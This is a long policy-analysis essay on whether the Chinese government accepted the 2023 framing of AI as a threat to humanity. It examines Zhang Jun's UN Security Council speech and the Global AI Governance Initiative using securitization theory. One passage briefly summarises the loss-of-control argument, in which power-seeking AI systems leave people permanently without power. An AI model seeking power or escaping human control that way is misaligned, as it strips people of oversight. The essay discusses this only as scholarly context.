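# How the Chinese government received the framing of AI as a threat to all humanity in 2023

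## The 2023 warnings and what accepting them would have meant

In 2023 many AI researchers, the heads of several leading AI companies and the British government warned that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger all of humanity. The warning came with a political demand that states put common safety above their rivalries, because everyone would share the danger. Together, the claim and the demand make up the shared-threat frame. China's response mattered because China and the United States lead the world in AI, and a safety agreement that left out either of them would achieve little.

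The Chinese government responded to the warnings in late 2023. On 18 October, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative). On 1 November, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in agreeing the Bletchley Declaration (the Declaration) at a British summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Observers still disagree about whether China accepted the warning or recast it, by keeping the language of a shared danger while changing what the danger is, who causes it or what governments should do about it. To judge between these readings, readers need to know what those who issued the warnings asked for, and what a government would have to say and do to be fairly called persuaded.

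### What the warners claimed and what they asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first of the year's prominent warnings, appeared on 22 March, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is an open letter with 31,810 signatories, who asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They described laboratories in an "out-of-control race" and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. They also wanted regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The signatories named no country, but a verifiable pause among all key actors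 would have had to include Chinese laboratories, and it is hard to see how that could have happened without Beijing's consent.

Accepting the next warning would have required much less. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and some professors from Chinese universities. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and said that only global action would be enough. The statement did not commit anyone to specific action, so a government could endorse it and still approve new data centres.

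The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published on 7 June, cited the experts' warning of the week before and promised an autumn summit on AI safety. It also announced that the British Foreign Secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. But it added that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would stress the importance of "likeminded allies", and that Britain, committed to an "open, democratic international system", would stand with those allies "to lead the way". It mentioned China once, as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI. An official in Beijing could reasonably have read the announcement as saying both that humanity was in danger and that a group of Western states meant to write the rules.

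*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the two dangers on which the British summit concentrated: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The best-known argument for the second danger is that some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, that some of those will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of these will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and leave people permanently without it. Many people dispute steps of this argument. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that AI scientists disagree about how likely such a threat is and when it might arise, and that some people in AI policy think the whole subject distracts from present harms such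 as biased sentencing algorithms. The unsettled science therefore gave Beijing a reason for reserve that was separate from rivalry.

### Securitization and the problem of the audience

Scholars of international relations analyze claims of this kind using the theory of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the standard version in a 1998 book. They treated security as a speech act. E-International Relations explains, using their own comparisons, that speaking of security is itself an action, like making a bet or a promise.

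*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how a securitizing actor declares that something of value, the referent object, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for exceptional measures that go beyond conventional politics. Securitization succeeds only if an audience accepts the case for those measures. The theory concerns whether the portrayal of the threat persuades, not whether the threat is real. In 2023 the scientists, the companies and the British government were the actors, humanity was the referent object, and a pause or moratorium was the clearest exceptional measure proposed. The audience that mattered was governments, above all those in Washington and Beijing.

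A government can also take AI seriously without going that far. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a logic of threat, used to justify emergency action against a direct danger in the name of survival, from a logic of risk, used to justify precautions such as safety margins and regulation against conditions that might one day lead to harm. A state that makes companies test and register their models may be acting on the logic of risk without ever having agreed that anyone's survival is at stake.

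Most securitization concerns a state or a nation. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) used the term macrosecuritization for cases in which what must survive is larger than a state, which for AI means humanity. The Copenhagen School had long held that such claims are at a disadvantage, because states easily cast one another as threats, while people who speak for something above the state have trouble finding an audience. Nobody holds an office from which to address humanity as a president addresses a nation, so the claim has to pass through governments, each with its own domestic audience.

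It also matters who claims to speak for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) warned in *Existential security*, a critique published in the middle of that year's debate, that security policy in humanity's name might end up serving "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They feared that a global security elite would carry it out within the existing international hierarchy. They were not writing about China, but their worry resembles Chinese officials' complaint about Western rule-making. A state can object to who is speaking and still believe in the danger, so such objections from Beijing do not by themselves show that it doubted the warnings.

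### Sears on why great powers refuse

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humankind. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls to the great powers. They can see humanity's survival as the priority and restrain themselves together, or they can put the nation's survival first, treat the rival as the danger, and seek safety in strength. Sears thought that which view prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of each view's domestic advocates, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization, the treatment of a threat to all humanity as grounds for extraordinary action, fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger.

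Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, reviews Sears's cases, in which the great powers agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter called for extraordinary action, but did not agree on international control of atomic energy, climate change or AI. Belfield questions some of this sorting. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so the treaty is an odd case to count as a success. The objection is also relevant to China, because a government's signature can prove little about what it will do.

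The atomic bomb is the closest case to AI because it was also a new technology whose dangers scientists warned about early. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist, and *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* summarises the argument. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, institutions had grown up around the weapons and made them hard to remove. The article suggests that this pattern may repeat with AI.

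Sears died in March 2023, six days before the pause letter came out, so his verdict on AI rests on the years before the warnings and doesn't take Beijing's reply into account. Events have not contradicted him on the largest point. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China (Ferguson 2026). But either country or both could have refused an agreement, so we can infer very little from its absence about what China in particular accepted.

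American organisations were also divided. In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, scientific and technical organisations tended to speak of a threat to humanity, while government bodies focused more on national security and some of them spoke of adversaries. Chinese officials who followed the debate would have found both framings, often in the same month.

### Five marks of acceptance

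The theory gives limited help in judging whether an audience has accepted a claim like this. Scholars who apply it have not produced a coherent method, according to E-International Relations, so any test of acceptance involves a choice and should state its criteria. Five signs of acceptance follow fairly directly from the parts of the theory and from the requests made in 2023.

1. Naming humanity as the thing in danger. Talk of national security, social order or the interests of developing countries does not meet this mark, however serious the tone.
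2. Naming catastrophe or loss of control as the danger. "Risks and challenges" could mean fraud, unemployment or forbidden speech.
3. Putting the threat above rivalry. A state that meets this mark treats safety as a reason to work with its competitors even while other quarrels go on, and does not make cooperation wait until those quarrels are settled in its favour.
4. Accepting limits on one's own development. The pause is the extreme case. Milder ones include a capability threshold beyond which a state would not let its companies go without proof of safety.
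5. Acting on it, through institutions, money, binding rules or agreements that would look different if the government did not believe in the danger.

A government can meet the first two marks with statements alone. The third is easy to meet in a speech but much harder in a negotiation. The fourth is the hardest, even for those who gave the warnings. When the UK government cited a danger to humanity, it used the same announcement to promote £900 million for computing capacity, including a new exascale supercomputer, and to welcome the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. No government imposed the moratorium requested in the pause letter. Many governments therefore fell short on the fourth mark, and if China did too, that alone would not show that Beijing rejected a message that others had accepted.

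A government that recasts the warning will often meet the first mark and sometimes the second, but will also name a culprit or propose a remedy that the warners never had in mind. This can be sincere, since an official may consistently believe both that AI could escape human control and that American policy is the main obstacle to doing anything about it. The marks can show which parts of the claim Beijing took up, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone there privately thought.

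### Who speaks for China, and in what vocabulary

Chinese policy on AI comes from several offices whose statements carry different weight. According to *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), Xi Jinping's speeches set the general direction, but he is not involved in day-to-day policymaking. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state abroad and publishes its position papers. The Ministry of Science and Technology regulates research and development and has an expert committee of officials and think-tank scholars. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, oversees online content and has decisive influence over AI rules. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that the science ministry generally favours looser control than the Cyberspace Administration does.

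So a striking phrase has to be traced to its source. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee issued a set of ethical norms that called for ensuring AI is always under human control. Taken alone, that wording is close to the second mark. Sheehan points out that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. They are therefore much weaker evidence than the same words from Xi would be.

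Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to anything from a model behaving as its designers intended to the survival of the political order. For years senior leaders have said that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable"; Xi used a version of the phrase before the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in 2018. Sheehan thinks that, in context, the phrase referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology, although English readers familiar with the debate about loss of control will take it to express that concern. On Sheehan's reading, "controllable" AI is AI that China commands and no foreign supplier can switch off.

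The meaning may have widened since. *AI Safety in China #20*, a specialist newsletter, treats the same slogan in a 2025 essay as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that concern growing in a framework that China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. But the older meaning persists. According to *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the main worry behind China's national standards for generative AI is output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Only the surrounding sentences can show which danger a Chinese official meant by AI anquan in 2023, and sometimes they are not enough to tell.

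Anquan is usually paired with development. "Security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security," Xi said in 2015, and officials have repeated the idea since. The formula gives the two equal weight and treats each as a condition of the other. Chinese scholars and policy advisers often add an older Party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The fourth mark conflicts with this saying. The pause letter called on governments to give up some development for the sake of safety, and for anyone who takes the saying literally, that trade makes a country less safe.

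Beijing had also been presenting AI to its own people as a security issue for some time. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government was doing this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This framing drew on old anxieties about technological weakness, the needs of regime security and great-power competition. ChatGPT intensified these concerns. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), its success raised fears in China of losing ground to the United States and fears for ideological and regime security. This framing treats the nation and its political system as the things in danger, and its remedy is to develop AI faster while controlling what it produces. The people who issued the 2023 warnings were competing with this view for the same officials' attention.

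Some stock phrases in Chinese diplomacy can be mistaken for acceptance. The best known is the "community with a shared future for mankind", Xi's standing formula for the international order that China says it wants. Xi was using it years before ChatGPT existed, on subjects unrelated to AI, so its appearance in a text about AI does little to meet the first mark. Since about 2019 Chinese officials have also called for "true multilateralism" in AI and opposed "exclusive blocs" that hold back other countries' technology. Qiao-Franco and van Beek regard some of the set phrases in AI policy documents, such as references to Xi's Global Security Initiative, as signals of loyalty to the leadership's line that seldom determine what a policy contains. Departures from the set phrases, or new wording attached to them, are more informative.

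The complaint about blocs referred to American export controls. In 2015 the United States barred Intel and other American firms from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. On 7 October 2022 it went much further, restricting exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened those rules on 17 October 2023, partly to catch chips that the American company Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits. American officials defended the controls on national security grounds. Beijing saw them as containment, an effort to hold back China's development through export controls and selective technology alliances. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, overcoming these constraints and the isolation that came with them became a practical aim of Chinese diplomacy.

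For anyone in Beijing weighing the third mark, the common threat was supposed to take priority over this rivalry. Xi announced the Initiative one day after the second set of controls. Governments do not normally draft such a text overnight, so those controls are unlikely to have prompted it, but the first set had been in force for a year.

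## China's speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, three months before Xi announced the Initiative. Britain held the Council's presidency that month. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from a group that follows the Council's work, lists the meeting as a signature event of the presidency, chaired by Foreign Secretary James Cleverly. China's permanent representative, Zhang Jun, gave a prepared speech organized around five principles.

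In the concept note Britain sent to members before the meeting, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Woodward (2023) wrote that leading experts had warned that more general AI, not yet developed, might "endanger humanity". She also raised nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. At the meeting, Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, said that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaking in a personal capacity, spoke of human extinction. By the time Zhang spoke, the UN's most senior official and a Chinese scientist had both presented AI to the Council as a possible threat to all humanity.

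### The five principles in order

According to the UN Security Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Zhang began by praising AI's uses in research, health care and self-driving cars. He then listed concerns about present-day harms: data privacy, false information, social inequality and disruption to employment. On international peace, he singled out the danger of misuse by terrorists or extremists. He called AI a "double-edged sword" and said that whether it proved good or evil would depend on how people used and regulated it. A government can hold this view, that the threat comes mainly from bad users, without believing that an AI system could itself become a threat.

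He then offered what he called preliminary observations, which China Daily (2023) promoted to "China's five principles for AI governance".

**Ethics first.** Zhang said that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries", so governments needed ethical norms and laws to keep the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse", as China's mission put it in its English text, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023). He immediately added that countries should be free to build governance systems suited to their own "national conditions", stage of development and culture. These positions are compatible if countries set their own rules on what a chatbot may say about politics but follow a common rule that its developers must be able to shut it down. Zhang did not distinguish between these two kinds of rule, so a government could cite its national conditions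 to reject almost any common rule.

Zhang came closest to the shared-threat frame when he discussed safety and controllability. He called safety a bottom line that countries must hold. He wanted the international community to set up mechanisms for risk warning and response, and to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. He also wanted AI systems tested throughout their lives, so that people could always press a stop button at a critical moment. He said leading technology companies should make clear who was responsible for their systems and avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

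The Chinese transcript, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2023), helps clarify two of Zhang's terms. The heading of this principle is *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe/secure and controllable", which is close to the slogan that Sheehan took in earlier speeches to mean sovereign control over technology. The neighbouring sentences support a different reading here, since they discuss uncertain technology, risks that escape human control and the means to halt a machine, and don't mention foreign suppliers or forbidden speech. The UN's English record translates the other term, 停止键, as "pause button", which could remind a reader of that spring's open letter. The Chinese means "stop key", and Zhang was asking for the ability to halt a system in an emergency, which is a much smaller request than a halt to development.

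"Risks beyond human control" could mean an AI system that its operators can no longer correct, or an accident or military escalation that nobody can contain. The speech's references to a runaway horse and a stop key support the first reading but do not prove it.

On fairness and inclusiveness, Zhang said that developing countries should enjoy AI products and services on equal terms and have more say in decisions about the technology. He accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. The singular comes from the Chinese mission's English text. The UN's translators wrote "certain developed countries", and the Chinese phrase (个别发达国家) can be singular or plural. Huang, an Oxford doctoral student, interprets the passage as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls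 in the guest column *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, and it is hard to see what else Zhang could have meant.

Zhang called for a "relative balance" between technological progress and safe use, and said the best way to reach it was open cooperation. In English, he also opposed "exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection". In Chinese, he opposed "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the phrase American officials had used for their policy of strictly guarding a few technologies. Both English versions of the speech lose this allusion, so the reference to Washington was clearer to Chinese readers than to most people in the room.

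Here Zhang made the complaint about containment part of his argument about safety. If openness is the way to balance progress with safety, then a country that restricts technology is making everyone less safe, as well as holding back Chinese industry. This recasts the danger as the fault of American policy. The argument has some force, because engineers who never meet cannot easily agree on how to test a dangerous system. But a ban on selling advanced chips does not prevent two governments from comparing safety tests. Zhang did not explain why comparing tests should wait until the ban is lifted, though he did not explicitly say that it should.

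On peaceful use, Zhang said that the purpose of AI was the common well-being of humanity. He suggested that the Council study AI's effects in conflicts, and opposed using it to seek military hegemony or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial integrity. He closed with Xi's phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" and promised that China would "continue to prioritize development" while maintaining common security.

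### What was old and what was new

Much of this was older than the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. On 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a Geneva meeting of the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) urged governments to keep "worst-case scenarios" in mind, build early warning systems, and require developers to ensure that AI is "always under the control of humans".

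The Chinese government was already making these complaints in 2022. The same paper called for ethical systems suited to national conditions, and opposed "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". Huang traces both points in Zhang's speech back to this paper. A week after it appeared, Zeng Yi (2022) wrote in China Daily, in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, that no "rich or ideological group or club" should monopolize AI. Zeng, who would brief the Security Council eight months later, sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

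Chinese diplomats had already paired warnings about AI with complaints about technology barriers in December 2021. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) warned that military AI might bring "disasters" to mankind and asked that people be able to suspend AI weapons at any time. It also asked countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology. The American chip controls of October 2022 later gave the diplomats much more to complain about.

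The most recent precedent was a short passage on AI in the Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), published that February to explain Xi's programme for international security. AI and other emerging technologies are fifteenth in its list of twenty priorities, between biosecurity and outer space. The government offered to discuss AI security governance with other countries and to help set up an international mechanism with broad participation. It mentioned "potential security risks" but named none. In a separate item on terrorism, it called for more study of how emerging technologies affect counter-terrorism, so existing policy already touched on the danger that Zhang singled out in July.

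Against this background, several things in the July speech do look new:

- The power to stop a machine, which the 2021 paper had asked for only in weapons, now applied to AI in general.
- Loss of human control had been something for governments to make their developers avoid. Zhang presented it as a risk for the international community to guard against together.
- Both position papers had warned against the "premature use" of technologies with serious consequences. Zhang asked leading companies to avoid *developing* them as well.
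- The 2022 paper had opposed obstruction without saying who was responsible for it. Zhang pointed to a developed country and gave it a motive, technological hegemony.

Zhang came closest to accepting limits on AI itself in his request about development. This was an easy request for China to make because he addressed it to the leading companies, and by Huang's account China was behind on the most advanced systems. Zhang did not propose a threshold beyond which development should stop, or anyone to enforce it.

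The warnings of that spring may well have prompted the stronger language on control, which came a few months later. The setting could also explain it, because Britain had chosen the subject and raised the danger to humanity in its concept note, and any competent delegation would have made its strongest statements on safety at such a meeting. It is not possible to distinguish between these explanations from the speech alone.

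### How much weight the speech can bear

Zhang was closer to the scientists on the possibility of AI escaping human control than the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, who did not raise it. DeLaurentis spoke of disinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses, and said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Each man also criticized a rival without naming it.

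Russia's representative doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI. He called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and opposed any supranational body to oversee it. Brazil's ambassador asked members not to "overly securitize" AI. Zhang raised none of these objections, and he claimed some credit for the topic by recalling that China had hosted an informal Council meeting on emerging technologies in 2021. But he did not go as far as Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, who said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. On Guterres's proposals, including the new UN body, Zhang said only that many of them "deserve our study".

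Of the five marks of acceptance, the speech comes closest to meeting the one on loss of control. Zhang mentioned humanity often, as the beneficiary of AI and as the one able to press the stop button, but he never said that humanity might not survive. He also did not put the danger above rivalry, since he attacked the rival in the same list of principles. His omission of extinction is weak evidence of disbelief, because he was reading from a prepared text and could hardly have answered what Guterres and Zeng Yi had said that morning. His drafters probably had Britain's concept note, which the UN circulated the day before, but a diplomat who shared the scientists' fear might still have preferred milder words.

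An ambassador at the Security Council delivers his government's position, and the overlap with the papers of 2021 and 2022 suggests that the drafters worked largely from language Beijing had already approved. The speech is therefore good evidence that by July 2023 the official line included a warning that AI might escape human control. Beijing evidently saw no conflict between that warning and the complaint about American policy. But the speech is poor evidence of how likely Xi or the rest of the leadership thought such an outcome was, because leaders who thought the fear exaggerated but wanted China to look responsible could have approved the same text as leaders who shared the fear. Nothing Zhang asked for obliged China to do anything, and Huang thinks that the wish for a good international image had dominated China's AI diplomacy up to then.

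News organizations emphasized different parts of the speech. Reuters led with the comparison of AI to a runaway horse, in a report the South China Morning Post headlined *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. Chinese state media, writing in English for foreign readers, emphasized diplomacy. CGTN's *China backs UN to build guiding principles for AI* (2023) highlighted the United Nations, China Daily's *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (Zhang, 2023) highlighted multilateralism, and Global Times' *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future* used Xi's phrase. None of these headlines mentioned the stop button, though headlines reflect editors' taste as well as policy. China was still complaining about access in December 2024, when Fu Cong, by then its ambassador, told the Council that AI was not a pie for a small group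 to divide, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

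## The Global AI Governance Initiative, clause by clause

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's programme of overseas infrastructure, trade and finance. His keynote speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), had two sentences on AI. They came under the fifth of eight steps, on science and technology, just after plans for joint laboratories and visits by young foreign scientists. Xi said that China wanted "sound, orderly and secure" AI development, but he named no danger. Elsewhere, speaking about economic relations in general, he said that China opposed "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling".

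Xi left the details to a separate text, which the Cyberspace Administration released, according to IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals. The Foreign Ministry posted the text on 20 October. Zhang (2023) then sent it to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, and the UN issued it as General Assembly document A/78/565 on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Zhang asked the UN to file it under five agenda items, most of them on development, information security or cybercrime. One was the Biological Weapons Convention, though the text contains nothing about biological weapons and Zhang did not explain the choice. The Chinese government submitted the Initiative to another UN body two years later, in *Contribution by China to the CSTD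 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

Some of the Initiative's wording predates the American chip controls of 17 October. On 23 August, Xi spoke in Johannesburg at the summit of BRICS, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He told the other leaders that the five countries had agreed to launch an AI study group (Xi 2023, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*). The group would be part of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, which was founded in 2016 to promote practical cooperation in information technology, according to the South African technology news site ITWeb. Xi asked the members to "jointly fend off risks" and to develop widely accepted standards, so that AI would become "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The Initiative's preamble repeats this passage almost word for word. The repetition is explicit in the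 Chinese text, where the paragraph begins "we reiterate" (我们重申) instead of the English version's "we call on all countries".

Huang sees the study group as offering developing countries an alternative to Western efforts centred on rich, AI-producing nations. Huang also finds the Initiative's timing striking, since it came just before both Bletchley and a new round of G7 talks on AI, and thinks it helped China set the tone.

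### The fate of humankind

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) has a three-paragraph preamble and eleven proposals. The Initiative first mentions AI's "huge opportunities", then its "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", which it does not identify. The next sentence, which calls AI governance a common task for all countries and says it "bears on the future of humanity", looks most like acceptance of the shared-threat frame.

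The official Chinese version is graver than the English. It describes AI governance as 攸关全人类命运, which means roughly that the fate of all humankind hangs on it. But in both languages the subject of the sentence is governance, and the sentence does not call AI a threat to humankind. A reader could agree with it because they think ungoverned AI might destroy humanity, or because they think the rules will decide which countries grow rich and which stay poor. The words for "humankind" and "fate" (人类命运) are also the first half of Xi's slogan "community with a shared future for mankind", which closes the Initiative's next paragraph, so a Chinese official might notice the slogan before thinking of extinction.

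The drafters seem to have modelled the preamble on the paper about military AI that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in December 2021. Both texts describe great opportunities, then unforeseeable risks, and present governance as a task all countries share. Both also call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security through dialogue. The stated purpose changed, however, from preventing "serious harms or even disasters" to mankind in 2021 to promoting AI that benefits humanity in 2023. The difference in subject may explain this, since disaster comes to mind more readily when discussing weapons. But the drafters seem to have worked from a text that mentioned disaster, and they left it out of the stated purpose in a year when scientists were warning that AI could cause one.

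Two Chinese specialists who later explained the Initiative read the danger in it differently from the people who gave the 2023 warnings. In an interview published in May 2024, Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said it concerned humanity's overall survival and development. But when asked about AI's security problems, Lang mentioned fake news, privacy and intellectual property. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, listed a widening gap between North and South among the risks raised in the Initiative. These comments show that informed readers in China could take the preamble seriously without reading it as a warning about survival, but they don't prove what the drafters intended.

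The English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative does not contain the words "catastrophe", "extinction" or "frontier". The Chinese version has no equivalents, and it also lacks the usual word for something going out of control (失控). Without a term for frontier AI, the Initiative applies the same rules to the most powerful models and the most trivial chatbots, unless the "risk levels" it mentions later were meant to separate them.

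### The eleven proposals

The proposals carry no numbers in the original. The table gives them in order, with the group to which each mainly belongs.

| No. | What the drafters ask for | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People-centred AI, and its use against climate change and biodiversity loss | Development |
| 2 | Respect for the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products | Sovereignty |
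| 3 | Action against misuse by terrorists and criminals; caution in military use | Shared danger |
| 4 | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source release, no blocs or supply barriers | Development and containment |
| 5 | Testing by risk level; AI always under human control | Shared danger |
| 6 | Privacy and data security | Everyday harms |
| 7 | No bias or discrimination | Everyday harms |
| 8 | Ethical rules, review and accountability | Everyday harms |
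| 9 | Wide participation, consensus, respect for national differences | Sovereignty |
| 10 | Technology to help govern AI, including AI itself | Shared danger |
| 11 | A greater say and more help for developing countries; talks on a UN institution | Development |

The fifth proposal contains most of what the British hosts at Bletchley would have recognised as AI safety. It calls for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", and for developers to make AI easier to explain and predict and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Developers who cannot predict what a system will do cannot be confident of correcting it. Huang finds the approach consistent with American, British and European proposals. But the Initiative does not specify how many risk levels there should be, who should do the testing, or what should happen to a system at the highest level. Huang's editor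 at the newsletter ChinaTalk added "whatever that means!" after the phrase about "tiered and category-based" management, which is a fair complaint. People warning of a threat to humanity wanted limits of the kind that would stop development. The risk scale could have included a top level that did this, but the Initiative does not set one.

In the third proposal, the danger comes from people: terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal gangs. The proposal also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible about military AI. Unlike the 2021 paper, it does not apply the rule of human control to weapons. On 30 November, China's Defence Ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, repeated the sentence about major countries and added that weapon systems must always stay under human control.

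The tenth proposal, on using AI to prevent AI risks, is compatible with both real worry about the technology and a policy of building more of it.

### Where the human-control clause came from

The history of the human-control clause's Chinese wording begins with the governance principles that the Science Ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued in June 2019. Those principles did not yet contain the clause, but the Initiative reuses several of their phrases, including the goal of AI that people can review, monitor, trace and trust. The committee had also called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The Initiative keeps the part about a beneficial direction but drops the call for research into those risks, which was close to what scientists were asking governments to do in 2023.

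The clause itself appeared in September 2021, in the committee's ethical norms. The Science Ministry's Chinese text contains the same sixteen characters as the Initiative: 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". In CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the clause comes just after a list of people's rights to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with an AI system and to terminate its operation. In that context, "human control" concerns a customer's ability to stop using an AI system at least as much as the danger of a machine that nobody can stop. The translators point out that the norms specify neither means of enforcement nor penalties.

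In November 2022 the Chinese government brought the clause into its foreign policy by including it in its position paper on AI ethics, beside the warning against premature use of risky technologies. Zeng Yi wrote in China Daily that the paper drew on China's own experience, and cited the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. China's submission for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, also contains both the clause and the warning.

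The Initiative includes the clause but not the warning. It also omits the early-warning systems and worst-case scenarios from the 2022 paper, and the stop button that Zhang Jun had requested in July. The duty still falls on developers, and no government commits to enforcing it.

Yet the clause had gained authority since 2021, when it was one ministry's soft law. By late October 2023 the same Chinese wording was in a text that Xi had announced and China had filed at the UN, which made it the position of the Chinese state. This doesn't establish that Xi had thought much about it. The wording is missing from his speech and from the list of "core components" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), given the same day. That list does include testing by risk level, opposition to exclusive groups, help for developing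 countries and a UN institution.

### Sovereignty

Under the second proposal, companies and governments that supply AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. The drafters oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". This would protect the state from harm done through what people read and hear. Huang connects the proposal with Chinese policymakers' fears after the release of ChatGPT, and notes that sovereignty had become a separate principle, whereas in July Zhang had spoken only of rules suited to national conditions. The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* relates the principle to "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine under which Beijing claims a right to censor the internet.

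Part of the proposal is ordinary, since many democracies also expect foreign technology firms to obey local law and worry about disinformation. But the Chinese version goes further than the English in two places. It says suppliers must also accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws (接受他国法律管辖), a phrase missing from the English. It also opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate opinion, rather than simply "using AI technologies" to do so, which limits the charge to countries that are ahead in AI.

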